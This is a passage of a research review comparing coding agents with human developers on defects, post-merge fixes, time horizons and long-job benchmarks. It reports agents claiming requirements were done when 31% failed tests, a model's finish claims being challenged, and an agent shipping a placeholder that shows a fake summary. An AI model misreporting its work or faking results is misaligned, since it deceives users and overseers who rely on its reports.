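The simplest remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user, copy any constraints into a list, and add the list to the context after every compaction. This kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of session. When the researchers asked a model to choose between obeying and breaking a constraint, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, barely better than guessing. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

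Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies the rules word for word into the context after each compaction. It brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents also didn't become overcautious. They completed 99% of a set of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. Putting a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that many scaffolds never compact, worked equally well.

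These methods work only for rules that somebody has stated clearly enough to copy. Wang and colleagues' tool also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a limit that the agent found in a design document. And a list that only grows will eventually contain rules that no longer apply. If the accounting program later accepts 500 characters, for example, somebody has to delete the old limit. Mohammadi and colleagues showed how much harm an outdated rule can do by giving agents code that followed good practice and varying the written standard that came with it. The agents followed good practice in every decision when the standard agreed with the code, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when an outdated standard required worse practice.

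Another approach is to train the agent to compact better. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a model a command for compacting its own history whenever it finished a stage of the work, such as finding the cause of a bug. A stronger model reviewed its practice runs and corrected when it compacted, what it wrote in the summary, and what it did next. The researchers trained the model on 1,052 corrected runs, then trained it further by rewarding it whenever its final code passed the tests.

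The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after the first stage of training and to 39.6% after the second. Some of that gain probably came from better coding. But the trained model solved fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its requests to compact its history, so the compaction itself helped. It helped even though the full history would have fitted in the context window, which suggests that clearing out old searches and failed attempts is useful even when there is room to keep them.

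AutoCompact always keeps the original task unchanged, so a limit stated there would survive. It would be less dependable at keeping a limit the user mentions halfway through. The second stage of training rewards only passing tests, so if no test uses a company name longer than 128 characters, a summary that drops the 128-character limit gets the same reward as one that keeps it.

The most reliable remedy for a rule like this one is to make breaking it cause an error. If the developer sets the column's maximum length to 128 in the database, or adds a test with a 129-character name, the import fails immediately and the agent can see why in the error message. A developer who has forgotten the limit gets the same message. Many instructions can't be enforced this way. For example, "show me your plan before you change anything" only works while it stays in the context.

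## Do agents and people leave different defects in finished code?

If an agent loses a 128-character limit during compaction, or a developer forgets it, the program ends up with the same defect. To compare agents' defects with people's, researchers need a classification that doesn't depend on who wrote the code or in which language. Two large studies use Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which Ram Chillarege developed at IBM Research around 1990.

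### Sorting defects by their fix

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) categorizes each defect by the kind of change that would fix it. "Orthogonal" here means that the categories aren't supposed to overlap. The examples below are invented defects in the sign-up site.

| Type | What the fix changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How the code sets a value | The count of failed logins never gets a starting value |
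| Checking | A test of an input or result | Nothing enforces the 128-character limit on company names |
| Algorithm | How the code works something out | The search for duplicate phone numbers skips the last account |
| Interface | How two pieces of code communicate | The page sends the country code where the server expects the phone number |
| Timing | The order in which things happen | Two people register the same number at the same moment, and both succeed |
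| Function, class or object | The structure of the code | An account has room for only one phone number |

ODC has two more defect types, for documentation and for assembling the finished program. Neither study uses them, because both examine single functions without their descriptions.

Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes describe what went wrong in a person's thinking, while ODC describes only the code. A developer who forgot the length check and one who never knew it was needed leave the same Checking defect. ODC is therefore convenient for comparing people with language models, but identical defects may still have different causes.

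### Most of the "defects" are warnings

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 Python and Java functions that people wrote for about 17,000 GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from the short description that came with each function. The models were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) adds 280,518 functions in C, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in place of ChatGPT. The later study reuses the earlier one's Python and Java code, so its agreement with the earlier results for those languages isn't independent confirmation.

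The researchers looked for defects with static checkers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, so they did not test whether the functions worked. They used Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. They sorted the checkers' 834 rules into the ODC types by hand and counted every warning as a defect.

Some warnings do point to real bugs. One Clang-Tidy rule would catch this:

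```
if (pthread_create(&thread, NULL, send_codes, NULL) == -1)
    report_error();
```

The first line starts a separate thread to text codes to new users. The function returns zero if it succeeds and a positive error number if it fails, so it never returns −1. If the thread doesn't start, the program reports no error and nobody gets a code.

Other warnings are about style at most. For example, ChatGPT wrote a function, maxFreq, that finds how often the most common piece of a text occurs, given a minimum and a maximum length for the piece. A checker would flag the function because it never uses the maximum length. The function can safely ignore the maximum, because any longer piece begins with a piece of the minimum length that occurs at least as often.

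### What the checkers found

The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning, then the share with at least one security warning from Semgrep, a separate checker.

| Author | Python | Java | C | Python, security | Java, security | C, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 34.3% | 45.9% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's models | 38.7% | 35.3% | 42.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
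| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 46.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Neither people nor models come out ahead overall. Qwen has the most functions with warnings in Python and the fewest in Java.

The models' functions were also only about half as long as people's. In C, people averaged 26.4 lines and gpt-oss 14.5. Dividing total warnings by approximate line counts gives about 30 per thousand lines for people, 47 for gpt-oss, 68 for Qwen and 141 for DeepSeek. If the short functions do the whole job, the count per function is the fairer comparison, and gpt-oss does slightly better than people. Improta and colleagues suspect that the short functions leave out error handling and unusual cases, which would make the count per line fairer, and people do better on that count. Running the functions would settle this, but most of them have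 no tests.

The kinds of warning differ more clearly. In Python, the most common warning for all three models was for unused arguments, which are inputs that a function accepts but never uses. DeepSeek's code had about 112,000 of them and Qwen's had 213,000, compared with 27,000 in code written by people. Some of these are probably real omissions, unlike the one in maxFreq. For example, a function that never uses the time limit it is given may wait forever.

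The experiment may have caused many of these warnings. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, DeepSeek and Qwen received the description along with the first line of the human function, which lists its inputs. If that line lists five inputs but the description covers only three, the model may well ignore the other two. ChatGPT's versions came from an older dataset, whose creators had prompted ChatGPT with the description. It chose fewer inputs than people did and left only 33,000 unused. But the prompt can't fully explain the warnings, because all three models received the inputs in C, and DeepSeek left almost four times as many unused as gpt-oss did.

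The models' code was also more repetitive than people's. Improta and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the next symbol in each author's code from the few symbols before it. People's code was the hardest to predict in all three languages after the researchers replaced names and values with placeholders. In Java, DeepSeek often left in lines that print messages to the screen, which developers commonly use for debugging and usually remove before release.

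Pylint's warnings about people's Python code were mostly Interface warnings, and nearly all of these came from one rule. The rule flags code that uses a method or attribute from outside its class when the name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. It produced 202,259 warnings, or 47% of everything Pylint found in people's code. Experienced developers often break this convention on purpose. Some of the warnings may also be false, because the researchers checked each function on its own, and without the surrounding class Pylint can't detect that a function is using its own class's internals.

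In Java, the most common warnings about people's code were for maintainability problems, such as functions with too many branches. Length partly explains this, since a longer function has room for more branches. The result is consistent with the finding that agents' code becomes more complex than people's as the agents extend it, because here each model wrote one short function and never had to change it.

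### Security flaws

In Python, the models' most distinctive security problem was command injection, which lets text from a user become part of a command the computer runs. For example, if a website puts the file name a visitor types straight into a delete command, the visitor can type text that deletes something else. The code scanner Semgrep flagged command injection 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in people's. In Java, DeepSeek's largest problem was writing sensitive information to log files, which Semgrep flagged about eight times as often as in people's code.

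In C, people's code had the largest number of serious security warnings (13,565, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss), mainly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Improta and colleagues conclude that the usual order reverses in C, but most of the reversal is due to people writing longer functions. Per thousand lines, there were roughly 1.8 such warnings for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. A Semgrep warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

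### A newer model

The models in both studies are old, and at least one newer model behaves differently. Improta and colleagues identified 27,346 tasks on which the older models' code had drawn many warnings, and gave 600 of them to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. Across the 600 tasks, its code drew 933 warnings and people's code drew 947, with a similar distribution across the ODC types. Its code did not have the older models' excess of boilerplate warnings.

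Opus 4.8's code had warnings on about two-thirds of the 600 tasks, and people's code had them on nearly as many. The researchers stress that the model still had warnings on so many tasks, but the result is better evidence that the gap between the model and people has closed than that it persists. The tasks are not typical, though, and the two may compare differently on easier work.

Security was the exception, with warnings in Opus 4.8's code on 30.2% of the tasks and in people's code on 22.7%. The difference was clearest in Python (28.0% and 15.5%). Command injection again contributed there, with 26 warnings in the model's code and 8 in people's.

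Each model wrote one short function in a single reply, without seeing the rest of the project or running anything, so none of these experiments tested an agent. An agent could run Pylint and remove an unused argument in its next step. It could also make errors that can't occur when writing a single function, such as overlooking some of the files that need to change.

### Fixes after a merge

A more direct test of finished code is whether somebody later had to fix it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) covers 6,774 pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by people, all merged into the shared code of popular open-source projects. The agents were Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025.

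For each merged change, the researchers looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, was merged into the same project within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files. Many of these were unrelated to the earlier change, so a language model read each pair and judged whether the second change repaired something the first had introduced. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes the model had verified and found that 90% were correct, both for agents' changes and for people's.

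The main comparison uses only the changes that the researchers could follow for a full 30 days within the period covered by both groups. Of the 2,012 agent changes included, 3.68% needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10% of people's changes needed a fix:

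odds for people = 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111

odds for agents = 0.111 × 1.62 = 0.18

chance for agents = 0.18 ÷ 1.18 = 15%

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.10 to 2.39, which would put the agents' rate in this example between 11% and 21%. The real rates are much lower, and the difference is between one and two extra fixes per hundred merged changes.

### Why agents' changes might need more fixes

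The comparison controls for the project but not for the task. A team may give its agents routine work and keep the risky changes for its best developers, or it may give agents the tedious bugs that nobody else wants to fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' pull requests were smaller than people's. If that is also true of these projects, the gap would probably be wider for changes of equal size.

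Difficult changes seem to need more fixes. When two agent changes in the same project touched the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) as the other had about six times the odds of a later fix. A fair comparison between people and agents would need both to attempt the same tasks, as in the two studies of single functions.

Review also affects how many faults remain in finished code. In other research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review by a person. If reviewers check people's changes more carefully, some of the extra fixes to agents' code are for faults that a reviewer would have caught in a colleague's work. The study can't show how large this effect is. Agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review overall, but within a single project they had received more review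 comments, presumably because difficult changes draw more comments.

These figures also include only the faults that somebody noticed and repaired. Developers who distrust agents may examine their code more closely after a merge and find more faults. The same agent product that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes. A person may have prompted many of these fixes. Asking an agent for another fix takes little effort, so a developer might merge a rough version and repair it the next day. Someone writing code by hand might make that repair before the merge, where the study doesn't count it. The gap between agents and people appeared on the first day, which fits this explanation.

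The 30-day limit excludes most design problems. If an agent or a person stores phone numbers as free text and this first causes trouble a year later, the change counts as needing no fix.

The extra fixes are therefore real, but they reflect both the agents of early 2025 and how people used and reviewed them, so they are weaker evidence that the agents' code itself was worse.

### Shared and distinctive bugs

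*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) now covers 126 studies. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs (the code does the wrong thing), 59% problems with reliability, speed or maintainability, and 48% syntax errors. These are shares of studies, so they don't measure how often each type of bug occurs. Only a handful of the studies looked at agents.

The survey found that most types of bug in AI-generated code also occur in people's code. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to write code to check whether the keys in a dictionary (a table of named values) were all lower-case or all upper-case. Its code tested each key for lower case without first checking that the key was text, so a numeric key could crash the program. People make this error too, and it would probably count as a Checking defect in ODC whoever made it.

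Gao and colleagues single out hallucination as particularly relevant to AI. A model may call a function or library that doesn't exist, in code that otherwise looks normal. A person can misremember a function's name but is less likely to invent a whole library. This is often a minor problem for a coding agent, because the invented call causes an error when the agent runs it, but it is more serious if no test reaches that line.

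Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 whole applications with five tools, including Cursor, Replit and Claude, in tests that ran up to November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout doesn't match the request | A calendar shows its days in one long column instead of a grid |
| Lost or wrong state | A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user drags a task |
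| Wrong business rule | A discount for orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 |
| Data errors | An update uses the wrong one of a ticket's two ID numbers |
| Failed connection to another service | The app uses a made-up access key |
| Security flaws | Ordinary users get answers drawn from private code |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup code |
| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent writes its own text-comparison algorithm when a library already has one |
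| Hidden errors | A failed request leaves "Generating…" on the screen |

No human programmers built the same applications, so we can't tell from the list which patterns are specific to agents. Most of them look like mistakes people also make. The students Ko and Myers filmed also copied code and missed a reference, and a tired developer could easily misread the discount rule. With two $30 items in the basket, the correct rule takes $6 off and the agent's version takes off nothing. The first pattern may be more specific to agents, at least to those that can't see the screen, because a person who opened the page would notice the problem with the calendar at once.

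People also write silent bugs, so DAPLab overstates the difference when it argues that traditional bugs are visible, because the program crashes or shows an error, while agents' bugs are silent. Apple's "goto fail" bug was silent, and people hide errors often enough that PMD has a rule against code that catches an error and does nothing with it. Semgrep's most common warning about people's Python code was for a missing check for unusual conditions, with 13,157 warnings, compared with 1,539 for ChatGPT's code.

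A stronger candidate for a distinctive defect is a fake result in the finished program. One of the applications was a journal with a button that summarises the day's entry. The agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so every request failed, and the app displayed a ready-made sentence beginning "Today was a good day". Developers use placeholders too, but they usually know they have done so. Someone who built the app by describing it to an agent may not find out until a summary contradicts the entry.

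## How well do agents do the long jobs that people do?

Few studies have given people and coding agents the same long job. METR's time horizons come closest on a large scale, because METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and runs agents on the same set. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks.

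For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a chance of success. It can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours. If β is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. If β is 0.6, those chances are 70%, 50% and 30%.

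A horizon uses human time to measure how difficult tasks are, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would do better than a person. People often fail at these tasks too, even ones far shorter than a day. So an agent that fails half of its 27-hour tasks may still do better than many of the people METR could hire to attempt them.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

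In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled around every seven months. At that rate it roughly triples in a year, compared with a tenfold increase at the new rate.

The 27-hour horizon is about three and a half working days, though some news reports made it sound longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the best models can finish tasks that take a person a full working week. Both figures are rough, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If tasks estimated at 40 hours would really take a person 20, the horizon comes out too long. Such errors affect the doubling time less, provided the estimates are wrong by a similar factor for short and long tasks. But the doubling time does depend on which tasks METR includes, as METR warned in January. At that time, the upper end of the plausible range for Claude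 Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. This made early progress look faster than it was. The leading models have long since passed that range, so the recent doublings are easier to compare with one another than the early ones.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

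METR also gave models tasks that require judgement and have no answer a program can check. In one, models had to design a test of AI systems that METR's researchers could use in their work. The researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results.

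Models are improving here too. Newsroom America reports that designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar is somewhat lower than what a researcher would want to run. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a time horizon or a doubling time, so nobody can say when models will catch up.

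In *TASTE*, Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness with a larger set of judgements. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and kept 92 pairs in which the scorers had strong and fairly consistent preferences. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% a few times in a hundred, so the result is weak evidence that the model shared any of the researchers' taste. The comparison favours people, because the only standard of a right answer is other people's preferences.

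The gap seems to extend beyond research to ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. According to Faisal, the author Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task the models can complete 80% of the time. He got 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while METR's chart would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

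Those ratios shouldn't be taken too literally. An employee may reject work that would pass an automatic test, or may give the agent a request so vague that a colleague would also get it wrong. No one timed and scored a second employee on the same requests for comparison.

### Two engineers and four models rewrite the same program

For its *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), the company Every had people and agents attempt the same long job, rewriting part of a working product. The product was Proof, an online editor in which several people can work on one document at the same time. After its launch, Proof kept crashing and sometimes duplicated documents.

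The problem was the design, which let the live document, database rows, tables derived from other data, and code for repairing inconsistencies all change what counted as the current text. When they disagreed, no rule determined which was right. A good rewrite makes one of them authoritative, turns the others into copies of it, and deletes the code that let the others make changes independently.

Two senior engineers and four models started from the program as it stood on 17 March 2026. The models couldn't search the web or see later fixes. The models' opening prompt described the code as "vibecoded slop" (vibe coding means letting an AI write code with little supervision) and asked how they would structure it if they started again. The engineers scored 96 and 89 out of 100.

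| What earned points | Maximum | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear plan with one authority | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| A simpler system | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Every route for changes goes through the authority | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No leftover old routes or unfinished parts | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Evidence that it works and past crashes won't recur | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
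| Changes survive a restart | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Reviewers read each plan and the resulting code, and checked which old routes the agent had deleted and which still worked. An agent got little credit for passing its own tests alone, because those tests might not cover the parts of the program that users rely on.

The models' plans were much closer in quality than their finished work. All four got at least 12.5 of the 20 points for planning, but their scores for simplifying the system ranged from 2 to 24 out of 25. Every notes that models often named the right authority early, then lost points by dropping code that guarded against past crashes. These category scores are less reliable than the totals because Every reconstructed them afterwards from the evidence in each run.

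Fable 5's score of 91 falls between the two engineers' scores, but the benchmark can't show that it is as good as a senior engineer. Each model has only one official run. Two AI graders separately gave Claude Opus 4.7's work 29 and 38, a gap larger than the one between Fable 5 and either engineer. The two human rewrites also helped set the scale, so they were bound to score well. Other sensible engineers might have designed something that fits the scale less closely.

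The models received different instructions after the opening prompt. Fable 5 ran at a higher effort setting than the others and got a follow-up prompt to check each principle in its plan against the code and tests. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Claude Opus 4.7 had written, and somebody twice challenged GPT-5.5's claims to have finished. So part of the gap between 91 and 63 may come from the prompts.

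The result does show that an agent has, at least once, redesigned a troubled production system about as well as experienced people did. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, the agents' programs grew more tangled at nearly every checkpoint. But in Every's test a person had already noticed that the structure was at fault and told the agents to replace it, while the agents in SlopCodeBench would have had to decide that for themselves.

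### When colleagues hold the requirements

Agents do far worse when they first have to find out what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 development assignments, each set in a real open-source project. The agent joins a simulated company of 26 colleagues and has to gather the requirements from them and from the company's records, some of which contradict each other. Hidden tests then score its code.

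In the set-up that Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that it needs. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines across 60 files, so the jobs are large even for a developer who knows exactly what to write.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
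|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it learned roughly 2% of the requirements they held.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right person, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. In Reason's terms, forgetting an intention in this way is a lapse, and most office workers have probably done the same.

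But missing information explains only part of the failure. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests, reducing its failed tests by more than two-fifths, but it still completed eight assignments. Seed Evolving improved by a similar amount on the tests and also completed no more assignments than before. There were so few completions that a small improvement in the completion rate could easily have gone unnoticed, but not a large one.

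Opus 5.5 often failed to turn requirements it had been given into working code. This accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement. The agent also often reported requirements as done when they weren't. Of the 826 it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour for this analysis, so the finer categories may contain errors, but the 255 failures come from running the code.

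Neither Xuan nor Cornelißen mentions any people attempting the assignments, so there is no human score to compare with 8 out of 101. A developer new to a company might also fail at least one of dozens of tests after eight hours. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the colleagues. Real colleagues might reply more slowly, but they might also mention a requirement the newcomer hadn't thought to ask about.

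Some agents can handle scattered responsibilities and simulated colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on a nine-hour day in each of 56 simulated companies, with 15 colleagues and a handbook of procedures. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets all its responsibilities and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%. The work consists of business tasks and a project shared between departments, not 3,000 lines of new code, so the higher score could reflect easier work as much as a better model. Cornelißen doesn't list Fable 5.2 among the models for SWE-CoWork.

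### What a human plan adds

If agents fail at long jobs because they plan badly, a good plan from a person should help a lot. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongCLI-Bench* on 20 programming tasks. They estimate that an expert would need more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, per task on average. The average task involves 104 files.

The best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, passed on 16.7% of single attempts. That figure is low partly because the researchers started with about 1,000 candidate tasks and removed the many that OpenAI's Codex could already do.

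They then gave two agents different kinds of help:

- **Test feedback.** The agent tries again after seeing how its last attempt did on the benchmark's tests, for up to three rounds.
- **Plan.** A person gives the agent the main steps before it starts, without any code.
- **Guidance.** The agent may ask a person for help up to three times. The person explains what to do next but refuses to write code.

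| | GPT-5.3-Codex, passed | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test feedback | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Feng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that human help is significantly better than letting agents correct themselves, or that the gains from self-correction are marginal. Self-correction using test feedback raised pass rates by 25 and 38 percentage points. Help from a human plan raised them by only 1.7 and 3.3 points more, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. If each agent attempted the 20 tasks three times, that would be one and two more successful runs out of 60.

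The plan saved time. Agents with a plan finished in about as long as a single attempt took, which suggests that they didn't also get test feedback. If so, the plan helped these agents about as much as test results did, and nobody has measured what a plan adds for an agent that already gets test results.

Both kinds of help were also better than a developer could usually give. The benchmark's creators had already solved every task, so whoever wrote the plans could draw on a working solution. The test feedback came from the same tests that decided the score.

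Test feedback improved the agents' results mostly through the information it gave them, rather than by allowing three tries. When the researchers ran each agent three separate times without feedback, at least one run passed on 20% of the tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex and 25% for Claude Opus 4.6. With feedback between the three attempts, the agents reached 40% and 55%.

The feedback also covered behaviour that already worked. In single attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex broke at least one existing test in 13% of runs. After two rounds of feedback, it broke none. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 22% to 5% after the first round, then rose to 10% because the last repairs introduced new regressions.

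### Do long jobs stall early?

Feng and colleagues also report that most tasks stall before they are 30% complete, and infer that agents run into trouble near the start. Averaged over the nine agents, though, exactly half of the attempts scored below 30%. Fewer than half did for five of the agents, including all but one of those using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The share ranged from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

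The score is the share of sub-tasks that work at the end, so it can't show when an attempt went wrong. An agent that writes nearly everything correctly and then breaks the start-up code in its last edit may score zero. Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step reading of Terminal-Bench runs is better evidence of early errors, although those runs were much shorter. The scores are consistent with that evidence, and so is the success of the plans, since a plan is most useful before the agent has committed to a bad approach.

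### A very long job that succeeded

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed in the 1990s, draws on large areas of modern mathematics.

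A computer-checked proof is a kind of program, with every step written in a formal language. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. An agent that gets a step wrong finds out as soon as it runs the checker, and can try again any number of times. Another agent can then use the finished result without reading its proof.

Software agents have no check as dependable as a proof checker. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents often built on their own broken code without knowing it, because the failing tests were hidden from them. A proof checker keeps false results out of a formal proof, but it doesn't catch bad design. If somebody defines a mathematical object awkwardly, every later proof that uses the definition takes more work.

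The requirement was also unusually clear, and no part of it was known only to a colleague. A mathematician can read the final statement and its definitions and confirm that they express Fermat's theorem, and after that the length of the proof doesn't matter.

The checker was only one reason the project succeeded. The agents also had a researcher directing them and a published human proof to follow, which is a far more detailed plan than anyone wrote for LongCLI-Bench. The work splits into many results that different agents can prove at the same time. To that extent METR wouldn't call it one long task, though the results do depend on shared definitions and on one another. Companies announce their successes, so we can't tell from one finished proof how often such projects fail.

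### Length or checking?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks when the kind of work stays the same. METR's time horizons depend on this pattern, which holds even for tasks with checkable answers.

A job's length in human hours predicts an agent's success much less well across different kinds of work. Choosing the better of two research proposals is a short job, and Fable 5 did hardly better than chance. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem is an enormous job, and agents finished it in 11 days. These two cases differ in too many ways to prove anything about checking, but they show that length alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent can do a job.

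LongCLI-Bench is the fairest test of how feedback affects agents, since it changes only the feedback and keeps the tasks and models the same. Pass rates more than doubled for one agent and more than tripled for the other, although the tasks were no shorter. In SWE-CoWork, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra got a complete list of requirements but no results from the hidden tests, and it finished no more assignments than it had without the list. A list of requirements seems to help an agent less than feedback on which parts don't work. But the benchmarks differ, and nobody has tested whether SWE-CoWork's agents would finish more assignments if they got the test results.

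So the lack of quick, reliable checking looks like the better predictor, at least for the jobs in these studies. It could matter during the job because an agent without a check can't repair an error it doesn't know about. It could also matter in training, where developers reward models for answers that a program can mark as right. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where such marking is easy. An agent may therefore be poor at judging proposals because it has had little useful training at it, in which case a better check during the job wouldn't fully solve the problem.

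People also miss faults when nothing points them out, as Basili and Selby's testers did. But a person on a long job can get feedback that no test suite provides, for example by asking a user whether a new form makes sense or noticing a colleague's hesitation.

Developers can write tests before the work starts, like the one with a 129-character company name, so that agents can check more of their work, but somebody has to think of each test. Agents could write more of these tests themselves, but deciding what is worth testing takes judgement. METR's researchers found the models weak at one version of this task, designing tests of AI systems.
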